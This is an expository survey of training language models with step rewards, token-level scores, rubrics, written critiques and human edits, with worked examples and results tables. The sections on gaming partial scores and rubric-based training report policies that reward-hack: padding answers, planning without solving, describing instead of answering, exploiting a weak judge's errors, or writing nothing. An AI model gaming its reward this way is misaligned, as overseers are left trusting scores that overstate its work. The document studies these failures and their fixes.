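Human step labels are expensive, so researchers soon looked for substitutes. Math-Shepherd, a method from late 2023, samples several continuations from each step and checks how many reach the known answer. If six of eight do, the step scores 0.75. *LeanPRM* (2026) recounts that OmegaPRM uses a tree search to do this with less computation. These scores can be wrong about whether a step is correct. A false step may score well because a capable model notices the error and recovers, and a correct step in a hard problem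 may score badly because the model fails later.

Other methods learn step scores directly from final answers. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats a solution as only as good as its worst step. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to judge each step and then the final answer, but rewards only the final judgment. Checking the steps helps with that judgment, so the model gets better at checking them. After training on 3,200 solutions, the 4-billion-parameter verifier performed strongly on a test of finding errors.

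Developers have been less sure about using step scores to train a policy. DeepSeek tried step reward models early in the development of R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the company's reasons: steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to judge, and a learned step reward leads to reward hacking and has to be retrained. R1's success with final-answer checks then made step labels look less necessary. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research on step rewards still focuses mostly on formal reasoning, where logic can be used to check each step. The steps in an explanation of autumn leaves can't be checked this way, so people, or a model that imitates them, have to score them.

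### Dense scores without new human judgements

Some methods derive a score for each word from existing pairwise preferences. *TLCR* (2024) gives GPT-4 a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, and asks it to improve the rejected one with as few changes as possible. If GPT-4 changes "the cold turns the leaves red" to "a pigment turns the leaves red", the removed words are labeled negative, the added ones positive and the rest neutral. A second model learns to predict these labels. If it gives a token a probability $D$ of being positive, PPO uses $2D-1$ as that token's reward, which ranges from −1 to 1.

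The paper reports better results on open-ended questions with its method than with whole-answer rewards or fixed scores of +1 and −1. But the people who labelled the data only chose an answer, and GPT-4 supplied the reason, which can be wrong. For example, if someone chose the longer answer because it was friendlier, GPT-4 may still identify the word "cold" as the problem.

Other methods score tokens without a second model. *TLCR* describes one that divides the reward model's score among the tokens according to how much attention that model gave each one. DPO's implicit reward is already a sum over tokens, so it also provides a score for each token. According to *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026), several recent methods train a model on outcomes and use its log-probabilities as token scores.

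| Source of the local scores | Example | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| People mark spans or steps | Fine-Grained RLHF | human judgements of the parts |
| A language model interprets a human choice | *TLCR* | that model's opinion |
| Sampled continuations and a known answer | Math-Shepherd | results of new checks |
| The reward model's attention, or token log-probabilities | implicit rewards | nothing |

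Methods in the last row can still help, because a policy may learn faster when the same total reward arrives earlier. The toxicity experiment is the best evidence of that. But these methods can't correct a mistaken guess about why someone preferred an answer.

### Whether final scores are enough in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that labels on each step may have less of an advantage over labels on whole answers than they seem to. They assume that each step has a hidden reward and that a label on the whole answer gives only the total. A learner can then look for step rewards whose totals fit the labels, and train on those rewards as if people had supplied them.

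The obvious danger is that errors cancel. A learner might rate one sentence a point too high and another a point too low and still get the total right. This works only if the two sentences always appear together. Suppose answers combine one of two openings with one of two endings:

| | Ending R | Ending S |
|---|---|---|
| **Opening P** | 2 | 0 |
| **Opening Q** | 1 | −1 |

The totals alone show that ending S is 2 points worse than R and opening Q is a point worse than P. Jia and colleagues generalise this. With $n$ labelled sequences of $H$ steps, the learned rewards misjudge a policy's value by at most roughly

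$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

apart from a term for the number of possible reward functions. $C$ measures coverage step by step, as the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some situation and how often the data does. Learning from step labels depends on the same $C$ in the worst case, so final scores cost at most a power of $H$ more. Earlier analyses had needed coverage of whole sequences, which can be exponentially worse. If the data makes ten two-way choices at random, any particular sequence is 1,024 times rarer than under a policy that always follows it, but each single choice is only twice as rare. The theorem also extends to pairwise preferences, with either a reward model or DPO.

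Its advantage largely disappears for ordinary language models. The "twice as rare" calculation requires different histories to lead to the same situation, as when a robot reaches the same spot by two routes. For a language model the situation is all the text so far, so different openings never lead to the same one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage number then becomes the one for whole sequences, which is 1,024 in the example. The theorem therefore gives little reason to think that learning from final scores takes few examples for text. It doesn't prove that step labels are better, because the same number applies to them in the worst case. A real reward model avoids the worst case by recognising similar sentences in different answers, which the coverage number doesn't account for.

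The power of $H$ could matter as well. If the error is proportional to $H^{3/2}$, the bound on the number of labels grows as $H^3$, a factor of 1,000 for ten steps. The number actually needed may be much lower, but a developer can't use a result that ignores such factors to decide which labels to buy.

The assumption about totals is a more basic limit, because a check on the final answer doesn't add up the correctness of the steps. The solution with "2 days in a day" passes that check, so no number of final-answer labels would show that people object to that sentence. A label based on a person's overall judgement would include the objection only if the person noticed the mistake and cared about it.

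The theorem also concerns fixed datasets. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that explore for themselves. They give an algorithm that learns efficiently from final scores when coverage is good. But they also construct a two-step problem in which learning from final scores takes exponentially many samples in the number of reward features, while learning from step rewards takes only about the square of the number of features. They also show that fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail completely, because the learner may get stuck where it learns nothing new from its attempts.

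### Gaming partial scores

Local scores give a policy more ways to exploit the reward. If the reward is a sum, the policy can make up for a bad step by adding others that score well. Adding "Red is a colour" to the leaf answer raises its total from 2 to 3, although the answer is no better and the false sentence is still there.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, saw this happen with a step reward model trained on Lightman's labels. The model gave high scores to steps that planned a solution and low scores to mistakes in carrying it out. The policy learned to plan and never solve the problem. Their remedy is to value a solution by its worst step. Each step up to the worst one receives that step's score, and later steps receive nothing:

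| Sentence | Judge's score | Credit when scores are added | Credit from the worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | +1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | +1 | 1 | 0 |

The third column adds each sentence's score to those that follow it. Padding raises these sums but can't raise the minimum. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on Qwen models, training with sums collapsed almost at once, while training with the minimum matched training on checked final answers in about 30% of the steps. The best model trained from the 7-billion-parameter maths version also used checked answers for a tenth of its training, and averaged 53.3% on five maths tests.

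Cheng and colleagues describe some policies that still gamed the reward by putting everything into one step or writing no solution at all. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward hacking is generally considered inevitable when step scores are the only reward.

Another defence is to reward each step for how much it changes the chance of solving the problem, rather than for the chance itself. If the chance is 90% both before and after a filler step, the step earns 0 instead of 0.9. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding the change, measured under any fixed policy, gives the same best policy as the true reward, whereas rewarding the chance itself can give a worse one. The toxicity rewards in Fine-Grained RLHF were changes of this kind. However, the proof assumes accurate estimates, and a policy can still exploit errors in a learned score. *Program Learning with Verifiable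 Rewards* (2026) therefore replaces the learned judge with a program that checks each step, which is possible only where a step has a formal definition.

Uesato and colleagues point out that process feedback can also remove an incentive to cheat. An assistant that is rewarded for a user's eventual satisfaction has a reason to steer the user towards wants that are easy to satisfy. If people judge each action as it happens, later changes in the user don't affect the reward for that action.

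### Local feedback in a supervised loss

None of this requires a policy gradient. The simplest supervised version gives each token its own weight:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t w_t\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

With a weight of 0 on the false third sentence and 1 on the others, the model imitates only the three true sentences. If the answers are fresh samples and the weights are advantages, such as the +0.25 and −1.75 in the first table, the gradient equals the policy gradient. On a fixed dataset, negative weights need a limit, because the loss can keep falling as the unwanted tokens' probability approaches zero.

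Uesato and colleagues used step scores to choose solutions for their model to imitate. The model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, the step reward model picked one, and the model continued from that step. SFT on the finished solutions gave 12.9% wrong answers and 3.8% faulty reasoning, about the same as choosing whole solutions with the outcome reward model (12.7% and 3.4%).

A preference pair can also give feedback on one part of an answer. Suppose two answers are identical except that the second corrects the third sentence. In the DPO loss, the first two sentences contribute equally to both implicit rewards, so they cancel. The loss therefore depends only on the text from the third sentence onwards, and no one has to assign weights. The fourth sentence is the same in both answers, but its contributions don't cancel exactly because it follows different text in each.

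CH-Wang and colleagues built pairs like this from their annotators' highlights. They had Llama 3.1 8B revise its own answers, fixing one disliked span at a time, and trained it to prefer each version to the one before. Human judges compared the resulting models, and the researchers converted the judgments to Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo rating |
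|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 1383 |
| Two sampled answers, ranked by a person | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and the first fix | 277 | 1525 |
| Original answer and the full revision | 277 | 1612 |
| Every successive pair of versions | 1,303 | 1634 |

A lead of 169 points over ordinary preferences corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. The rating rests on only 263 comparisons, though, and the lead could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 247 points. The models trained on revisions also went through SFT on the revised answers first, although SFT alone didn't raise the rating.

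Training on such similar answers risks likelihood displacement, for the reasons Razin and colleagues gave. DPO sometimes broke down completely on the successive versions, and CH-Wang and colleagues got their best results with a variant designed for closely matched pairs. Pairing the original with the full revision gave nearly the same rating as using every version in between, so most of the improvement came from what the annotators had pointed out rather than from presenting it one correction at a time.

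## Rubrics, written criticism and edits

CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators helped the model mainly by pointing out what was wrong with its answers. People can also explain a fault or correct it themselves. Take the leaf answer whose third sentence claims that the red pigment is rust from iron in the sap. A reader who spots the mistake could:

- check the answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for this question, and mark "names the pigment correctly" as failed;
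- write a critique, such as "The pigment is anthocyanin, which the leaf makes itself. It isn't rust";
- edit the answer, so that the third sentence becomes "The pigment is called anthocyanin."

A rubric is written for a question, so a judge can apply it to any number of new answers to that question, while a critique or an edit is written for a single answer. This matters for online training, because a policy generates far too many answers for people to criticise or correct them all.

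### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into rewards by giving each criterion a weight and having a language model check each one separately. If $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

They used a weight of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are mistakes to avoid. A rubric for the leaf question might look like this:

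| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Says that chlorophyll breaks down | 1.0 | yes |
| Says that many trees make a red pigment | 1.0 | yes |
| Names the pigment as anthocyanin | 0.7 | no |
| Mentions the effect of the weather | 0.3 | yes |
| Avoids false statements | 0.9 | no |

The answer scores 2.3 out of 3.9, or 0.59. Deleting the sentence about rust would raise the reward to 0.82, and correcting it would raise it to 1. The separate judgements show that the problem is with the pigment, but the policy still gets only one number. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token, so any penalty also falls on the true sentences.

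In a second version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, and nobody has to set the weights by hand.

Language models wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science training questions, usually working from a reference answer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini graded them, and GRPO used the grades to update the Qwen model. Gunjal and colleagues tested the medical model on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on the judge's rating without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7%.

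A smaller experiment, with 3,500 training prompts from HealthBench itself, separates the rubric from the knowledge that went into it:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| GRPO, judge rates the answer | 23.9% |
| GRPO, judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| GRPO, model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| GRPO, rubric written by people | 34.8% |
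| GRPO, model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer added about 8 points to the bare rating, as did giving it a rubric written without one. A rubric based on a reference answer added 12. So it helps both to use a list and to know what a good answer contains.

GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the main HealthBench results, so a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have scored higher on the test too. The science result is less vulnerable to this problem because a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong.

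### Checklists with a supervised loss

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call their method "Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback", but they trained the policy with DPO on a fixed set of pairs.

Viswanathan and colleagues took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. For each one, several small models wrote answers of varying quality, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model listed the ways an answer could fail. Each possible failure became a yes-or-no question with a weight. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, then wrote two answers to each instruction, and the large model scored both on every question. Where a program could check a requirement, such as whether the text contains a certain word, its result counted for half the score. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs whose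 scores differed most on at least one question and marked the answer with the higher total as preferred.

For comparison, they labelled pairs with Skywork, a leading reward model, and with the same large judge but no checklist. InFoBench and FollowBench test whether an answer meets all the requirements in a detailed instruction.

| Source of the DPO labels | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
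|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Large judge, no checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Large judge with checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The second and fourth rows used the same judge, so the checklist accounts for most of the difference between them. The checklist helped most on detailed instructions. The reward model did better on general chat, so the paper's title is too broad. Skywork was also much better at predicting which answer people prefer, scoring 89.9% on a set of hard chat comparisons against the checklist's 80.7%. Here too, the more accurate judge didn't always train the better policy.

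### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Viswanathan and colleagues found early on that some models learned to hack the reward by describing an answer instead of giving it. To prevent this, they added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly. Work in 2026 found that the problem is more fundamental.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) looks for two kinds of failure. In the first, the judge misapplies the rubric. The team, which includes three of the researchers behind *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models then checked the same answers against the same rubrics.

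When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the training reward kept rising after the stronger judges' scores had levelled off. Early in training on medical questions, all three stronger judges rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met, and late in training they rejected 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both training judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted half of a two-part requirement, credited claims that the answer only implied, or passed answers that discussed the right topic without making the required claim. A judge making the last mistake might pass the rust sentence because it discusses the pigment.

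The second failure happens even when the judge applies the rubric well. After training with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions, the three strong judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were more complete (+1.07), but less concise (−2.91), less relevant (−1.10) and less accurate (−0.85).

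One reason, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest, is that about 90% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% for avoiding something. Similarly, without its last row, the leaf rubric gives the answer 2.3 out of 3.0 with or without the rust sentence, so the policy can add more false sentences without lowering its score. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a medical criterion that rewards advice to consult a healthcare provider, which a policy can meet by adding the same disclaimer to every answer.

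The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once. Writing more pitfalls may not be an easy fix. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfalls from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that model-written pitfalls were too vague, because a useful pitfall has to anticipate the policy's mistakes.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in training and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to track quality. Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a science benchmark peaked at 67.5% around step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600, while its training reward stayed high. With dropout, the score fell to about 53%. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent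 it, and stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have worked better than either full run.

It is hard to know when to stop training, because the training reward doesn't show when further training stops helping. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sample answers, and measure how likely the model would have been to write those answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the strong judges' scores.

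Other proposed fixes change the rubric or how its scores are combined. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that some aspects of quality got worse as the total score rose. Its method compares answers with each other separately on each aspect, so that an aspect with many criteria can't outweigh the rest. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins.

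### Turning a critique into a better first answer

A critique contains information that a rubric score omits, but no standard loss accepts a paragraph of criticism. The simplest solution is to have the model use the critique to revise its answer, then run SFT on the revision. The prompt during SFT contains only the original question, so the model learns to write the improved answer without the critique.

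*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) did this with summaries. Training on the model's revisions worked better than training on summaries written by people, even though the human summaries were of higher quality. The paper suggests that a model can imitate its own revisions more easily. In a test that asked models to remove particular words, only models with 175 billion parameters followed the feedback accurately, though much smaller models can now do it.

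Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, kept the revisions but changed how much each one counts. Llama 3.1 8B answered a question, read a critique by a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, and revised its answer. The update was

$$\big(R_{\text{revision}}-\bar R_{\text{first attempts}}\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(\text{revision}\mid\text{original question})$$

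The baseline $\bar R$ is the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose that a quarter of the first attempts are right and every revision is right. GRPO would normally compare the revisions with each other, so each would have an advantage of zero and the model would learn nothing. With the first attempts as the baseline, each revision has an advantage of 0.75. A wrong revision would get a negative advantage, whereas SFT on correct revisions would ignore it.

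A second method trained the model both to answer and to predict the critique. The table shows results for first attempts, made without a critique. Knights and Knaves is a set of logic puzzles about who is lying, and LitBench rates stories out of 10.

| Training | Knights and Knaves | Math500 | LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 37.6% | 4.2 |
| GRPO on first attempts | 37.3% | 52.6% | 6.8 |
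| GRPO on first attempts and revisions | 35.2% | 52.3% | 6.4 |
| Learning from weighted revisions | 80.2% | 54.8% | 8.8 |
| Predicting the critique | 88.0% | 56.7% | 8.4 |

The third row shows that letting a model read critiques during training isn't enough. The model can learn to use a critique when it has one and still make the same mistakes without one. On another puzzle, though, this method did nearly as well as the two new ones.

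Replacing each critique with a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect gave worse results, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critic was about thirty times the size of the learner, and its critiques could give the learner information about the puzzles that GRPO on first attempts alone did not provide. The gains over that baseline may therefore come partly from a small model learning from a larger one.

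### A reward model that writes

Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, tried to get corrections from ordinary preference pairs. Their reward model reads an answer and writes a better one. Each pair trains it to turn the rejected answer into the preferred one and to repeat the preferred answer unchanged.

PPO then compares the policy's answer with the reward model's version. Each token gets +1 until the two first differ. From there on, a token gets −1 if it differs from what the reward model would have written at that point, and 0 if it matches. If the reward model has learned to correct the leaf answer, every token through "The pigment is" gets +1 and "rust" gets −1.

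With GPT-4 as the judge, this version of PPO beat ordinary PPO in 68% to 88% of comparisons and DPO in 60% to 80%, across three tasks and two models. It barely lengthened summaries, while ordinary PPO lengthened them noticeably. Without the positive scores to balance the negative ones, Llama 2 7B learned to write nothing 86% of the time.

The paper calls this language feedback, but no one gave a reason or corrected anything. The preferred answer in a pair is usually a separate answer to the same question, so the two may differ from the first word on, and most of the differences may have nothing to do with why a person chose it. Like the other methods that derive token scores from pairs, this one may make the labels easier to learn from, but it adds no human judgement.

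### Learning from the model that has read the critique

Newer methods skip the revision. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the same model as both student and teacher. The student answers a question $x$. The teacher is the same model with feedback $f$ added to its prompt, and it recalculates the probability of each token in the student's answer. The advantage of a token is

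$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose that after "The pigment is", the student gives "rust" a probability of 30%. With the critique in the prompt, the probability falls to 3%, so the advantage of "rust" is $\log 0.1\approx-2.3$. The critique doesn't apply to the first sentence, so the tokens in that sentence keep about the same probabilities and have advantages near zero. The critique's effect on the model's predictions determines each token's credit, so no one has to mark the span the critique refers to.

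Hübotter and colleagues tested this on programming problems, where the feedback was error messages and failed tests. Qwen3 8B reached 48.8% on LiveCodeBench with the new method, compared with 41.2% with a well-tuned version of GRPO. The new method also matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. On science questions and tool use, where there was no written feedback, they gave the teacher a successful attempt at the same question instead. The new method was better on average, but on biology questions, for example, GRPO ended 3 points ahead for both models tested. The gains on programming grew with model size, probably because larger models make better use of feedback in their prompts.

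*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) applies the same idea to users' follow-up messages, which can provide useful feedback without a rating. For example, if a user asks for a yes or no and gets a paragraph, the reply "I said YES or NO only" lowers the teacher's probability for the unwanted words.

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) argues that existing versions of this kind of training don't guarantee that an update raises the reward, and that judging one token at a time can miss the later effects of an early choice. For example, if the leaf answer had begun "Like an old bicycle, a leaf", even a model that had read the critique might go on to write about rust, so the opening is the part that needs to change. The paper's method accounts for these later effects and comes with a proof that it improves the policy.

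### When words should teach faster than scores

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, develop a theory of how much more informative feedback can speed up learning. In their main example, the learner must find a hidden solution with $L$ steps and $S$ options for each step. They measure difficulty by the length of the longest series of attempts in which feedback on the earlier attempts always leaves the next one's reward uncertain. The values in the last column are for $L = 4$ and $S = 10$, ignoring constants.

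| Feedback on an attempt | Difficulty | Four steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | $S^L$ | 10,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | $SL$ | 40 |
| What the first wrong step should have been | $L$ | 4 |
| The whole correct solution | 1 | 1 |

A learner told only whether its whole answer is right may have to try every combination of steps. If it is told where the first mistake is, it can solve one step at a time, and it does not have to guess if it is given a correction.

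The gap between the first two rows arises because the score is all-or-nothing, not because it is a number. With a score that counted the correct steps, the learner could also change one step at a time and see whether the score rose, which would take about 40 attempts. Words have a clearer advantage in the third row, because a score can't identify the right option.

Xu and colleagues also prove that, by their measure, language feedback is never harder to learn from than rewards if it reveals every difference in reward. A critique that praises the style of the leaf answer but overlooks the rust doesn't meet this condition. The proof also assumes that the learner can tell which explanations of the problem fit the feedback, and that the feedback is right on average. The theory gives a reason to expect critiques to help in training, but the experiments don't measure how much, because the researchers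 only prompted a language model to play Battleship and Minesweeper and didn't change its weights.

### Corrected answers as training data

An edit shows the learner where a mistake is and how to correct it, as in the third row of that table. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes two ways to use an edit. The model can imitate the edited answer with SFT, or treat the edited answer as preferred to the original and learn from the pair. Learning from the pair is safer when a user has fixed one problem and left others, because it requires only that the edited answer be better than the original, while imitation requires it to be good.

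Pairs made from people's edits differ from the usual ones because the policy wrote only one of the two answers. If the edits contain text that the policy would rarely write, the coverage problems of offline training affect the preferred answer in every pair.

Meta collected edits while training the part of Llama 3 that reads images. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators chose between two answers and could then correct mistakes in the one they had chosen. An edit produces a ranking of three answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Suppose the leaf answer with the rust sentence beats a worse answer. An ordinary pair would reward the whole answer, including the rust sentence. The ranking adds a pair in which that answer loses to a version without the rust sentence.

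Meta also did the reverse, having language models insert small errors into good answers to make rejected ones. These pairs show exactly what is wrong with the rejected answer, but they cover only the kinds of mistake the editing model inserts.

*HelpSteer3* (2025) is a larger collection of human feedback and edits. Specialists in science, coding or languages other than English supplied more than half of it. In most cases, one group commented on an answer and an editor then revised it using the comments. The dataset also contains pairs of good and bad edits, and the bad ones shortened the answer by an average of 122 characters. The researchers think the editors who made the bad edits followed their own opinions instead of the comments, and that deleting text was less work than writing it. A policy trained to imitate every edit would also learn this habit of deleting text.

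### What this means for the dispute

Feedback with reasons doesn't favour either side by its nature, since each kind works with a supervised loss and most also work with a policy gradient:

| Feedback | Supervised use | Use with a policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric or checklist | DPO on the better- and worse-scoring answers | GRPO on the score |
| Critique | SFT on revised answers | revisions weighted by advantage |
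| Edit | SFT on the edit, or DPO on edit and original | a reward model trained on the ranking |

Hübotter and colleagues' method can be described as either imitation or reinforcement learning. Its loss is the KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's predictions, the usual loss for training one model to imitate another. But they prove that its gradient is a policy gradient with the advantages given above, so the argument over whether to call it reinforcement learning is again about terminology.

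The experiments don't include a clean comparison of the algorithms. Gunjal and colleagues used only GRPO, and Viswanathan and colleagues used only DPO and left policy gradients for later work. The study of revisions comes closest. In it, plain SFT on correct revisions did worse than the weighted update, which supports learning from failures as well as successes. DPO also learns from both.

In practice, it is hard to get human criticism of answers generated during training. People have time to criticise and correct each answer in a fixed set, but online training produces answers so quickly that a model has to write the critiques, unless users happen to supply them. Rubrics are a compromise, because people can write the criteria once and leave a model to apply them.

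### Who writes the feedback

In most of these studies, people produced very little of the training signal. Viswanathan and colleagues used no human annotation, so language models produced everything in the signal except the users' instructions. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics drew on reference answers, some of which stronger models may have written.

In Gunjal and colleagues' comparison, rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers did as well as rubrics written by people. Rubrics written without reference answers did about 4 points worse than rubrics written with them. The most important human contribution may therefore have been a good reference answer rather than the wording of the criteria.

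The risk is that the same mistake enters the rubric, the judging and the written criticism. If the model that writes the rubric has wrongly learned that leaves contain rust, it may list "mentions iron" as a criterion. A judge with the same error will enforce it, and a critic with that error will fault answers that leave it out. The training reward would look excellent despite the mistake. Comparing several judges catches only the errors they don't share. Mahmoud and colleagues' three strong judges agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with one another. This suggests that the judges apply criteria well, but it isn't evidence that the criteria were worth including.

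Cost explains why developers accept these risks. Yang and colleagues list prices per million tokens of $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output with GPT-4o-mini, and $3 and $15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Suppose that grading an answer takes 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, and that a policy writes 16 answers to each of 20,000 questions:

| Grader | Cost per answer | Cost for 320,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
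| GPT-4o-mini | $0.0006 | about $190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.0135 | about $4,300 |
| A person, at the $1.65 that Wu's team paid to mark one answer | $1.65 | about $530,000 |

Policies learned to exploit the judge that needs the least compute. Even machine grading can take longer than training. On eight Nvidia H100 processors, Viswanathan and colleagues needed about four days to score their answers and three hours to run DPO. They averaged 25 scores for every checklist question. Using five cut the grading time by more than half, but the resulting models were less reliable on the hardest instructions.
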